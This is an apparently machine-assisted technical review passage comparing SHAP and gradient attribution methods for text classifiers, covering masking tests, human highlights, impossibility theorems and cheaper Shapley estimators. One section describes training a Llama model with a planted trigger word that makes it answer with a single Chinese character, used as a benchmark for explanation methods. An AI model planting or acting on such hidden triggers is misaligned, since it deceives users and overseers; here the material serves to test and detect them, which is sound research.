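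Researchers also differ in how many tokens they mask and how they measure the effect. In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10% and measured how well the classifier still predicted the correct labels. Eggen and colleagues masked up to half of the tokens and measured the probability of the class the model had originally predicted.

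### Opposite results on BERT

Atanasova and colleagues tested explanation methods on BERT and two older types of network. The models judged pairs of sentences, classified film reviews and classified tweets. Gradient methods scored better overall, but the overall scores average five properties: faithfulness under masking, agreement with human highlights, how well an explanation predicts the model's confidence, whether similar reasoning gets similar explanations across models, and whether it does so across texts.

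The table shows the combined scores for BERT, where higher is better, and the masking results alone, where lower is better.

| Method | Combined: pairs | Combined: reviews | Combined: tweets | Masking: pairs | Masking: reviews | Masking: tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 0.754 | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
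| Shapley sampling | 0.479 | 0.481 | 0.667 | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 0.553 | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 0.185 | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

Gradient × input with the L2 norm beat Shapley sampling on every measure in the table. Shapley sampling also took about 330 times as many arithmetic operations on the sentence pairs and about 4,500 times as many on the film reviews.

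The masking results support gradients only for the two tasks with short texts. On the film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, even the L2 version did no better than random scores. The Shapley figure for sentence pairs, 56.05, may also be a copying error, because both it and its standard deviation are identical to those for random scores.

Shapley sampling predicted BERT's confidence better than the L2 version of gradient × input did, with an average error of 0.071 on the sentence pairs, compared with 0.078. We would expect this because Shapley values add up to the change in the output, a property called efficiency.

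The two versions of gradient × input start from the same 768 products per token. The L2 norm squares the products, adds them and takes the square root. The mean adds them and divides by 768, so it ranks tokens exactly as the ordinary gradient × input score does. The winning method, the L2 norm, was therefore a variant, and the ordinary method did about as badly as Shapley sampling on the masking test.

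The cause is probably that positive and negative products cancel when they are averaged. Atanasova and colleagues suspect instead that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between tokens, but dividing every score by 768 can't change a ranking. A token with products of 3 and −3 has a mean of 0 and an L2 norm of 4.2. A token with products of 1 and 1 has a mean of 1 and an L2 norm of 1.4, so it ranks higher than the first token by the mean but lower by the L2 norm. The L2 norm also discards the sign.

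Eggen and colleagues got a more favourable result for SHAP in 2025. SHAP and gradient-weighted attention performed about equally on short film-review sentences. The table shows the average falls in probability for longer IMDb film reviews and AG News articles.

| Method | IMDb: top tokens removed (higher is better) | IMDb: only top tokens kept (lower is better) | AG News: removed | AG News: kept |
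|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| Raw attention | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Random scores | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |

SHAP led three of the four comparisons, gradient-weighted attention led the other by a wide margin, and raw attention came third each time. Both attention rows show the best version of each method, which uses the classification token's attention to the other tokens. Eggen and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients or either version of gradient × input, so their results don't directly contradict the 2020 ones.

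They also calculated exact Shapley values for sentences of up to 15 tokens. Removing the top tokens by exact value lowered the probability by 0.215 on average, compared with 0.216 using SHAP's estimates. More model calls would therefore not have improved SHAP's result on this test, at least for sentences this short.

### How the test's own mask affects the result

In a removal test, masking a set of tokens T lowers the output by v(all) − v(all except T), where v is the same value function that Shapley values average over. Eggen and colleagues used BERT's mask token both to calculate the exact Shapley values and to run the test, so the Shapley values were already based on the outputs that the test measured, whereas the gradient methods had not used any masked texts.

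If the classifier were additive on masked texts, removing a set of tokens T would lower the output by exactly the sum of their Shapley values. Removing the tokens with the highest Shapley values would then give the largest possible fall for any size of T. A gradient method would do as well only if its gradients predicted the effect of inserting mask tokens.

This advantage is legitimate if the user wants to know what happens when mask tokens replace words, but it is a problem if the question is about ordinary text, because SHAP and the removal test use the same unfamiliar inputs and can share the same error. In SHAP's sentiment notebook, hiding "like this" lowered the log-odds by 4.56 with mask tokens and by 0.94 with dots. A removal test would confirm the larger effect if it used mask tokens and the smaller one if it used dots.

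Atanasova and colleagues' study probably had the opposite problem. Their method of hiding one token at a time replaced the token with zero, BERT's padding token, and Shapley sampling probably did the same. The test used a mask token instead, which would put both methods at a disadvantage, while gradient × input needs no replacement. A fairer comparison would test every method with several replacements, including some that none of the methods had used.

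Removing more text for one method than for another can also bias a test. Atanasova et al. and Eggen et al. avoided this by masking the same percentage of tokens for every method. Other tests use the size of the scores as well as their order. In one, each token is kept with a probability equal to its score, so a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the text.

Huang and Chan showed how much this matters by running the test on IMDb reviews with a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version). Saliency kept 21 words and got 0.087. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, and only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better. It kept 62 words.

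Their correction raises each method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models they tested. On the removal version of the test, however, random scores still ranked first of nine methods on one model and second on the other for short film-review sentences.

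The results also depended on the model. Averaged over five datasets, gradient × input scored 0.878 on the corrected removal test with one model, compared with 0.779 for random scores. With the other model it scored 0.493, slightly below the 0.499 for random scores. Huang and Chan didn't test SHAP, but their results are a good reason not to trust a ranking based on a single model and a single test.

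### Agreement with human highlights

Some datasets include the words that people marked as reasons for the label. Comparing an explanation with these highlights requires no masking, but it measures plausibility, which is whether the explanation looks right to people. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate a certain actor's name with good reviews. A faithful explanation would highlight the name, which would lower its score because no annotator had highlighted it. Atanasova and colleagues found that models with high faithfulness scores didn't necessarily have high agreement with the human highlights.

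In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) prefers human highlights for high-stakes uses and criticizes removal tests. Removing words creates unfamiliar texts, and the network may compensate for a missing word through another route. There is also no correct answer to check the results against. These criticisms are reasonable, but they don't show that human highlights are evidence of what the classifier used.

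Mihaila compared a new method, ExpNet, with thirteen baselines, including random scoring, on BERT. Mihaila measured each method by its F1 score, which is high only if an explanation includes most of the highlighted words and few others.

| Method | Film-review sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.330 | 0.276 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.345 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.362 |
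| Best established method | 0.350 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.473 |

SHAP did better than integrated gradients on the film reviews, though their confidence intervals overlap. On hate speech it did worst of the twelve established methods. It may not have beaten chance there, but this is hard to judge because the paper gives two different sets of results for the random baseline.

On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the established methods all scored between 0.323 and 0.356. These differences mean little because each method had to mark 15 tokens as important, which covered nearly all of most sentences.

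ExpNet's lead doesn't measure faithfulness, because Mihaila trained it to predict which words an annotator would highlight. It is a small network that takes BERT's last-layer attention weights as input. For two of the three tasks, the training highlights came from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we asked a language model to highlight the important words without running the classifier, its highlights might agree very well with people's, but they would contain no information about the classifier.

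SHAP can be faster than a gradient method. In Mihaila's timings, SHAP took about one second to explain each text, while integrated gradients took about five.

In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared integrated gradients, attention rollout and KernelSHAP on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier in a small qualitative study. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" most consistently, and rollout often highlighted punctuation and the start marker. KernelSHAP's scores were noisy, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that they vary between random seeds. Kancharla reported no faithfulness scores and instead judged whether the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, so the study is weak evidence about which method describes the classifier best.

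### Planting a rule in the model

A more direct test is to train a model to follow a known rule and check whether an explanation finds the words that trigger it. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) did this in *XAI-Units* with a Llama model of about one billion weights. They added the rare word "Bumfuzzle" to some of its training prompts and taught the model to answer those prompts with a single Chinese character. The same prompts without the word kept their normal answers. The model generates text rather than classifying it, but the explanation methods work the same way.

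They trained two versions, one that kept most of its general ability and one that responded more reliably to the trigger but became much worse at other tasks. The score is roughly the trigger's share of the positive credit, so 1 is ideal.

| Method | More reliable version | More capable version |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding one token at a time | 1.000 | 0.078 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.669 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.367 | 0.018 |
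| KernelSHAP | 0.135 | 0.013 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.040 | −0.006 |

The methods rank in the same order for both versions, but only the first version gives strong evidence for that ranking. With the more capable version, every method gave the trigger less than 8% of the credit on average, and the scores varied more between prompts than between methods.

Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same values, and both replaced hidden tokens with an empty string or a space. With enough masks they would agree, so the gap between 0.669 and 0.135 must be mostly estimation error. Lee and colleagues instead attribute it to KernelSHAP's linear model, which they say fails to fit a non-linear network. A poor fit can make the estimates noisier, but more masks would still bring them closer to the Shapley values. Shapley sampling took about ten times as long as the other methods, and here the extra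 computation clearly improved the result.

Planting a rule in the model makes it possible to score explanations without masking text, but the training data still gives an advantage to methods that delete words. Deleting "Bumfuzzle" leaves a prompt almost identical to one that Lee and colleagues used to train the model's normal behaviour, so hiding one token at a time compares two texts like those in the training data. Shapley sampling also needs prompts with half of their words missing, and integrated gradients needs blends of the trigger and a blank, which never occurred in training.

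This probably explains why Shapley sampling scored only 0.669. If the trigger alone decided the answer, whatever else was visible, every ordering would give it all the credit, and sampling even one ordering would give a score of 1. The lower score therefore suggests that other words also affected the answer in heavily masked prompts. Shapley sampling may have described the model's behaviour on those prompts correctly and scored lower because the planted rule didn't hold there.

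Hiding one token at a time is also unusually easy to get right when the trigger is a single word. If the trigger worked only alongside a second word, the method would do less well, because hiding either word would remove the whole effect and each would get full credit for it.

Lee and colleagues included conflicting features in their tests on tabular data. Suppose one feature adds 4 to the output and another cancels it. They treat 4 and −4 as the correct attributions, which are the changes in output when the first feature is revealed before the second. In the other order, neither feature changes the output. Shapley values average the two orders, so the exact values are 2 and −2. A gradient method may give 0 and 0, because the cancellation switches off the neuron that would carry the gradient.

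On networks with hand-set weights, Shapley sampling had an average squared error of 0.055, compared with 0.175 for integrated gradients. On networks that had learned the rule from data, the errors were 0.068 and 0.060, so Shapley sampling no longer had an advantage, possibly because training spreads the rule over many neurons. Even exact Shapley values would have had some error, since knowing which features matter doesn't determine how to divide the credit among them.

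Arras and colleagues tested whether an explanation points to a verb's subject, without planting anything. Their test needs no masked texts or special training, but it relies on the assumption that a model chose the right verb because of the subject. Another word, such as "both", could also have indicated the right verb.

### Which differences matter most

The studies agree on little, partly because "SHAP" and "gradients" each refer to several methods. In Atanasova and colleagues' tests on BERT, replacing the L2 norm with the mean cut the combined score for gradient × input on sentence pairs from 0.796 to 0.364, a larger change than switching to Shapley sampling. In Lee and colleagues' trigger test, Shapley sampling scored five times as high as KernelSHAP.

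| Study | Model | Gradient method compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT | Gradient × input, L2 norm | Masking, with a probable mismatch | Gradients ahead on short texts |
| Eggen and colleagues | BERT | Gradient-weighted attention | Masking, with a matching mask token | SHAP level or ahead, except for removal on IMDb |
| Mihaila | BERT | Integrated gradients | Human highlights | One win each on the two informative tasks |
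| Lee and colleagues | Llama, 1 billion weights | Integrated gradients | Planted trigger word | Shapley sampling far ahead |

The two masking studies used the same type of model, so the model is unlikely to explain their disagreement. The different gradient methods and the choice of mask are more likely causes. Text length may also have contributed, because ordering-based estimates need more model calls for longer texts. None of these studies ran the obvious experiment, which is to test SHAP and the L2 version of gradient × input on the same BERT classifier with several replacements for the masked text.

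The evidence doesn't yet support a general claim that SHAP's extra passes make its explanations of text classifiers more faithful. It does suggest that a well-estimated SHAP explanation predicts the effects of masking well, and that a poorly estimated one can be worse than one from a faster gradient method.

### Limits that more computation can't remove

Some objections would apply even if the estimates were exact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the axioms don't make Shapley values a good measure of importance. It describes drawbacks of conditional and baseline value functions, and points out that a sum of separate scores naturally describes an additive model but not one whose features interact.

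Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values are useful for the questions people have. Someone who gets an unwelcome decision usually wants to know why it wasn't a different one, or what to change. Shapley values can mislead them about what to change. For example, "bad" has a near-zero score in "not bad film", even though deleting it would make the text much less positive.

Shapley values divide the credit for one prediction and were never meant to predict the effect of an edit, which a single model call would show. Interaction scores would also show that "not" and "bad" work together. These points answer the claim that Shapley values are wrong, but they are a weaker defence of how people use them, since a chart with one coloured score per word makes it easy to read each score as the effect of changing that word. Gradient methods also give one score per token, so this problem is no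 reason to prefer them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It covers every method that is both linear and complete, meaning that the scores add up to the change in output, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. For reasonably flexible types of model, including neural networks, using these scores to infer how the model behaves near an input can do no better than random guessing. Related results cover finding spurious features and advising people how to get a different outcome.

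For example, suppose two networks each take a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. The first network's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 between those points. The second's rises from 0 to 2 halfway, then falls to 1. Completeness requires both methods to give the feature a score of 1 in both networks, even though a small increase at the input would raise the first network's output and lower the second's.

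Words don't change by small amounts, but the same problem arises when one word replaces another. SHAP uses only the outputs for masked versions of the original text. Two classifiers could give identical outputs for every masked version of "a great film" and still give opposite outputs for "a decent film". Their SHAP scores for "a great film" would be the same, even if SHAP evaluated every masked version.

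The theorem shows that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail on some models in a broad class, not that they usually fail on classifiers people train in practice. Shapley sampling did find most of the planted trigger's effect in Lee and colleagues' more reliable model. But users can't tell from the scores whether their own classifier is one of the bad cases. The theorem doesn't cover saliency or ordinary gradient × input because they aren't complete, but they may still be inaccurate.

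Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question first and then querying the model directly. To check whether a sentiment classifier relies on actors' names, for example, a user could swap the names in 200 reviews and compare the outputs before and after. This takes 400 model calls, fewer than SHAP's default budget for explaining one review.

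## Ways to make black-box Shapley explanations cheaper

The compute needed for a SHAP explanation depends on how many masked texts the classifier has to process and how much compute it uses on each one. Better sampling schemes reach the same accuracy with fewer masked texts, but a long review can still require thousands. To reduce compute much further, a user has to accept a different kind of explanation, such as one score per sentence or scores that come from another model.

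### Scoring words or sentences instead of tokens

The simplest way to reduce model calls is to use fewer players. Suppose a 200-token review has 160 words in ten sentences, and we can cut it into 40 five-token phrases.

| What gets a score | Number of players | Calls for 25 orderings | Calls for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 200 | 4,977 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| Words | 160 | 3,977 | 1.5 × 10^48 |
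| Phrases | 40 | 977 | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Sentences | 10 | 227 | 1,024 |

Scoring whole words instead of tokens reduces the number of calls by only a fifth, while scoring sentences reduces it by more than 95%. Alternatively, the user can run all 1,024 sentence-masked versions and get exact values with about a fifth of the calls needed to estimate token scores. Exact values don't change with the random seed, which is an advantage because KernelSHAP's rankings vary so much. Deleting a whole sentence also usually leaves readable text, so the masked versions are less unusual inputs for the classifier.

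The drawback is lost detail. A sentence like "The acting is superb but the plot is dull" may score near zero although both halves affect the prediction. The score of a piece also generally differs from the sum of its tokens' scores. In "not bad film", for example, "not bad" scores 2.5 as one piece, while the separate scores of "not" and "bad" add up to 2.67.

A user can recover some of the detail by starting with large pieces and splitting the important ones. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier methods for language models that go from paragraphs to sentences or words in this way. For the 200-token review, we could score the ten sentences with 227 calls, then split the two with the largest scores into their 40 tokens and keep the other eight whole. Scoring these 48 players with 25 orderings takes 1,177 calls. The total is 1,404 calls, or 28% of the number needed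 to score every token. But, as with PartitionExplainer, we would probably never split a sentence whose words have effects that cancel out.

### Training a model to predict the scores

Reviews share many of their important words, so a model trained on thousands of reviews and their explanations can predict that "dreadful" matters in a new review without masking any words. Researchers call this amortization, because the user does a large amount of computation once and spreads it over many explanations.

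Yang and colleagues built such a predictor for their BERT classifiers. They stored the scores from 25 orderings for 25,000 Yelp restaurant reviews and used 9,815 existing explanations for MNLI sentence pairs. They trained on 80% of each set. The predictor is another BERT model whose final layer turns each token's vector into one score, and training minimizes the squared difference from the stored scores. It explains a new text in under 50 milliseconds.

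The predicted scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the 25-ordering scores on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI. KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks reached 0.51 on Yelp and 0.60 on MNLI but took 400 to 600 times as long. The predicted scores may have done worse on MNLI because the training set was smaller. MNLI scores are probably also harder to predict, because the label depends on how two sentences relate, and few words point to the same label in every pair.

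A user can improve the predicted scores by running a few orderings on the text and averaging the results with the prediction. The table shows the rank correlation with the 25-ordering scores.

| Orderings run on the text | Yelp: orderings alone | Yelp: with predictor | MNLI: orderings alone | MNLI: with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.61 | – | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
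| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.84 | – | 0.75 | – |

The predictor is worth about three orderings on Yelp and two on MNLI. By five orderings it adds little. (The published algorithm adds the predicted scores to those from m orderings but divides by m instead of m + 1. This makes the scores too large, by about half when m is 2, but doesn't change their ranking.)

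Training does not force the predicted scores to add up to the change in output. The user can find the gap with two model calls and spread it equally over the tokens, but this corrects only the total.

A more serious problem is that the predictor doesn't test the classifier on the text it explains. Yang and colleagues expect it to miss some important rare words, which the added orderings can pick up. If a classifier reacted to a planted trigger word that never appeared in the training texts, the predictor could not detect this. It is therefore a poor tool for finding unexpected behaviour, a common reason to want an explanation.

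A trained predictor always gives the same scores for the same text, but retraining it can change them. Scores from two predictors trained on the same data with different random seeds had a rank correlation of only about 0.76. When each predictor was trained on a newly sampled tenth of the data, the correlation fell to 0.45 on MNLI and 0.40 on Yelp. The paper calls this stable, although 0.40 is the lowest correlation it treats as acceptable for KernelSHAP.

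Yang and colleagues masked the tokens that each method ranked highest. Masking the predictor's choices affected the classifier's accuracy more than masking those of KernelSHAP run with 200 masks, but less than with 2,000. The predictor's explanations therefore seem much better than those from a quick SHAP run and worse than those from a slow one.

### How many explanations repay the training

Yang and colleagues found that training on about 5,000 Yelp reviews was enough for good performance. Computing the training scores for that many reviews takes 255 hours, or more than ten days, on one A100 processor, at 184 seconds per review for 25 orderings. If the classifier is a paid service and each review has 200 tokens, computing the scores takes about 25 million model calls.

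How soon this pays off depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Since the predictor is about as accurate as three orderings on Yelp, the fairest comparison is with running three orderings on every text. Leaving out the time to train the predictor, the break-even point is then

5,000 × 25/3 ≈ 42,000 explanations.

The correlation of 0.61 came from using the full training set of about 20,000 reviews, which raises the figure to about 167,000. A company that explains every review it receives could reach that number, but an analyst who wants to understand a few hundred predictions is better off running the orderings. The user also has to repeat the work for each new classifier, including an updated version of the old one.

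The training scores may not need to be so accurate. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stochastic Amortization* that a predictor can learn from noisy scores that take little compute, as long as they are right on average. In the six orderings of "not bad film", "not" gets −1, −1, 5, 7, 0 and 7. None is within 2 of the Shapley value, which is their average, 2.83, but a model that minimizes squared error does best by predicting that average. If the training set contained many similar phrases, one random ordering for each could be enough. Random errors slow training, but the predictor reproduces systematic errors, and training on scores from a biased estimator worked poorly in the paper's tests.

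Covert and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, with each image split into 196 patches. The predictor was far more accurate than the scores it had learned from. Its error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 masks, although the training scores used about a tenth as many. They also compared the two approaches at equal total computation, which allowed 2,440 masks per image for KernelSHAP alone, or 2,257 masks per image plus training the predictor. The predictor had the lower error even with only 250 images to explain.

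If three orderings per text were enough to train a text predictor, the scores for 5,000 reviews would take 31 hours instead of 255, and after 5,000 explanations the predictor would have saved as much time as it took to build. The idea is promising, but the image results don't show whether it would work for text. Every picture in the test had the same number of patches, whereas reviews vary in length and contain rare words that may appear only once in the training data. Noisier scores might also require more training texts.

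### FastSHAP on text

FastSHAP trains its predictor without stored scores. It masks each training text at random and adjusts the predictor so that the scores of the visible tokens add up to the classifier's output on the masked text. In effect, it runs KernelSHAP's regression on all the training texts together.

FastSHAP did badly when Yang and colleagues tried it on their BERT classifiers. Its scores had a rank correlation with the reference of 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI, both lower than KernelSHAP's with 200 masks. The main difficulty was memory, because the classifier and the predictor both had to fit on the graphics processor during training, which left room for only one text and 32 masks at a time. Training was unstable and took three days even after a long search for better settings.

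They argue that using 32 masks per text amounts to learning from unreliable KernelSHAP scores. Covert and colleagues' analysis suggests that this can't be the whole explanation, because a predictor can average out random errors if it trains long enough. On images, they found FastSHAP about as accurate as their own method for the same amount of computation. The poor result on text therefore seems to come more from tiny batches and unstable training than from a flaw in the idea, and a processor with more memory might improve it.

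### Finding a few important interactions

A different approach is to assume that a few words and groups of words determine most of the classifier's behaviour on a text. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, looks for those groups using a Fourier transform, which writes v(S) as a sum with one coefficient for each possible group of tokens. The sum adds a group's coefficient when an even number of its tokens are visible and subtracts it when the number is odd.

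"Not bad film" has eight coefficients. The constant is −0.375, the coefficient for "not" is −1.375, and the one for the pair "not" and "bad" is 1.625. The other five are at most 0.375 in absolute value. Keeping only the first three gives an estimate of 2.625 for the full text, compared with true log-odds of 3, and the estimate for every masked version is within 0.63 of its true value. These three coefficients account for 96% of the variation in the eight outputs. The best additive model accounts for only 41%, because it has no term for the pair.

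A 200-token text has far too many groups of tokens to check individually. SPEX chooses its masks so that the outputs give sums of many coefficients. Since few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the measurements with certain tokens switched between visible and hidden. A coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the switched tokens, so SPEX can identify the tokens in the group from the pattern of sign changes. The switches follow an error-correcting code, so it can still identify them when a few outputs are misleading.

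With Kang and colleagues' settings, SPEX needs about 3,840 × log₂(M) model calls for M players (here, tokens). A 200-token text needs about 29,000 calls and a 1,000-token text about 38,000, so five times the length takes only about 30% more calls. Earlier methods for finding interactions could handle only about 20 players. But SPEX can fail if the classifier's output doesn't depend mainly on a few groups of tokens.

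Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed model. They asked it a true-or-false question about a runaway trolley that was heading away from the people on the track, and it answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP's token scores attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley" and didn't show how words acted together. SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle.

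### Fitting decision trees to the outputs

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of model calls by using the fact that when a group of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs within it usually do too. In samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the groups one word smaller also had coefficients among the largest. Decision trees suit this pattern because they build up combinations one feature at a time.

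ProxySPEX runs the classifier on randomly masked versions of a text, fits a set of trees that predict the output from the mask, and computes coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. The trees approximate the classifier on that text only, and the method needs only the classifier's outputs.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with 2 to 8 times M log₂(M) calls, which is about 3,100 to 12,200 for a text of M = 200 tokens. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words classified by DistilBERT, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. It was only about three times as fast, because fitting the trees takes time and DistilBERT is quick to run. Needing fewer calls should matter more with a slow or paid classifier. Even 3,100 calls is six times SHAP's default for text, so ProxySPEX makes it practical to compute interactions but doesn't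 reduce the calls needed for ordinary SHAP scores.

Both papers evaluate an explanation by how well it predicts the classifier's output on random masks, measured by R². Perfect predictions have an R² of 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP's R² can be negative. Even the exact Shapley values for "not bad film" have an R² of −0.34, so a negative R² doesn't necessarily mean that the Shapley values were badly estimated.

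Predicting masked texts well doesn't guarantee much better Shapley values. Only groups with an odd number of tokens affect Shapley values, so the largest coefficient in the example, 1.625 for the pair "not" and "bad", has no effect on them. The three-number approximation gives 2.75 for "not" and zero for the other two words, which is close to the true values, but it would give the same scores without the pair's coefficient.

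*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX. Both methods fit trees to the outputs, but ProxySHAP calculates the Shapley values or interactions directly from the trees' leaves. It can use deep trees, whereas ProxySPEX has to simplify them because its calculation can grow exponentially with their depth.

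ProxySHAP can also correct the trees' mistakes. By additivity, the classifier's Shapley values equal the trees' values plus the values for the difference between the classifier and the trees. ProxySHAP estimates the second part from the same outputs, so the correction takes no extra model calls. The correction reliably helps for single tokens, and makes ProxySHAP work much like RegressionMSR, the most accurate estimator on the 14-token film reviews. For interactions, the correction is noisy. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 players, and for medium-sized problems it helped only with more than 10,000 calls.

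Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than both ProxySPEX and the best regression method for interactions, and it worked with more than 1,000 features. The larger tabular tests could measure error against exact answers because the models being explained were trees, which may also favour a tree-based substitute. ProxySHAP still had lower errors on transformers and other models, but its accuracy on a 200-token review remains uncertain, as it does for the other estimators.

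### Using gradients or attention to save calls

Someone with access to the classifier's weights could use a gradient method to choose which tokens to score separately. For the 200-token review, they could keep the 20 tokens with the largest gradient scores as separate players and put the other 180 into ten groups. With 30 players, 25 orderings take 727 calls instead of 4,977. However, a word with a misleadingly small gradient, for example because of saturation, could end up in a group and get no score of its own.

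This hybrid reads the gradients of the classifier it explains, so it is no longer a black-box method. The same applies to any method that uses the classifier's attention weights. A user with access to gradients could instead run integrated gradients, which needs no masked texts, so the hybrid is worth its 727 calls only if its explanations are more faithful.

Other hybrids need no masked texts to explain a new input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) presents AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head so that the combined attention predicts the effect of removing part of the input. It performed about as well as methods that need much more computation. Because AT2 learns from the model's own behaviour, it is better evidence of what the model uses than Mihaila's ExpNet, which learns from human highlights. However, AT2 does not predict Shapley values. The results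 for AT2, ExpNet and Eggen and colleagues' attention-based Shapley values do not show whether gradients are a good way to choose tokens for SHAP.

### Explaining an open model in place of a closed one

A user who pays for every call can run SHAP on a cheaper open model and treat the result as an explanation of the expensive one. This method still needs only outputs from the expensive model, but the scores describe the open model, so the user needs evidence that the two models behave alike.

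Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, use two checks to decide when a cheap model's explanations can replace an expensive model's. Before starting, they explain up to 50 texts with both models and test whether the cheap model's explanations are at least 90% as good as the expensive model's at predicting the expensive model's answers on masked texts. Then they compare the two models' answers on each new text, and run SHAP on the expensive model if the answers differ.

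One way to cut the cost is to compute explanations with a cheap language model and use the expensive one only for texts on which the two disagree. Researchers tested this with 12 language models, using KernelSHAP and LIME with 1,000 masks per text. For GPT-4o on film-review sentences, the best cheap model reduced the cost about tenfold when they paid to use it through a service and 14-fold when they ran it themselves. On multiple-choice exam questions, the savings were only about five- or sixfold. Disagreements limit the savings. If the models disagree on 10% of texts, explaining those texts with the expensive model already costs 10% of the original bill.

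The first check can also be expensive. Explaining 50 texts takes 50,000 calls, which Liu and colleagues priced at over $100 for GPT-4o. Someone with only 50 texts to explain might therefore save nothing.

Their measure of quality is also fairly lenient, because two explanations can predict the same answers on most masked texts and still rank the words differently, especially if masking rarely changes the answer. A test on GPT-4o itself is more convincing. They added misleading examples to its prompt until its accuracy on film-review sentences fell below 80%, then removed the examples with negative scores. Accuracy rose to 94.0% with scores from a cheaper model, 94.2% with scores from GPT-4o and 87.1% when they removed examples at random. The cheaper model's scores were therefore good enough to find harmful examples, although that is easier than ranking the words in one review.

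*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) goes further and calls the closed model only once, to get its answer. An open model, Qwen-8B, then estimates how likely that answer is for different masked versions of the input, and a LIME-style regression turns these estimates into word scores. On 50 exam questions, Picov and Goru compared the five highest-scoring words with five that people had marked as influential. Their method had an F1 score of 0.51, versus 0.37 for a method that queried GPT-4o mini for every masked text.

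That comparison measures agreement with people, so it can't show that GPT-4o mini relied on the same words as Qwen. The method also has no check for cases where the two models behave differently. A single call to the closed model can't provide one, because the model's answer to the original text contains no information about how it would respond to a masked version.

Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the cheap model to match the expensive one more closely, which could reduce disagreements. But once the user has an open model that matches well enough, they also have access to its gradients and could use integrated gradients instead of SHAP.
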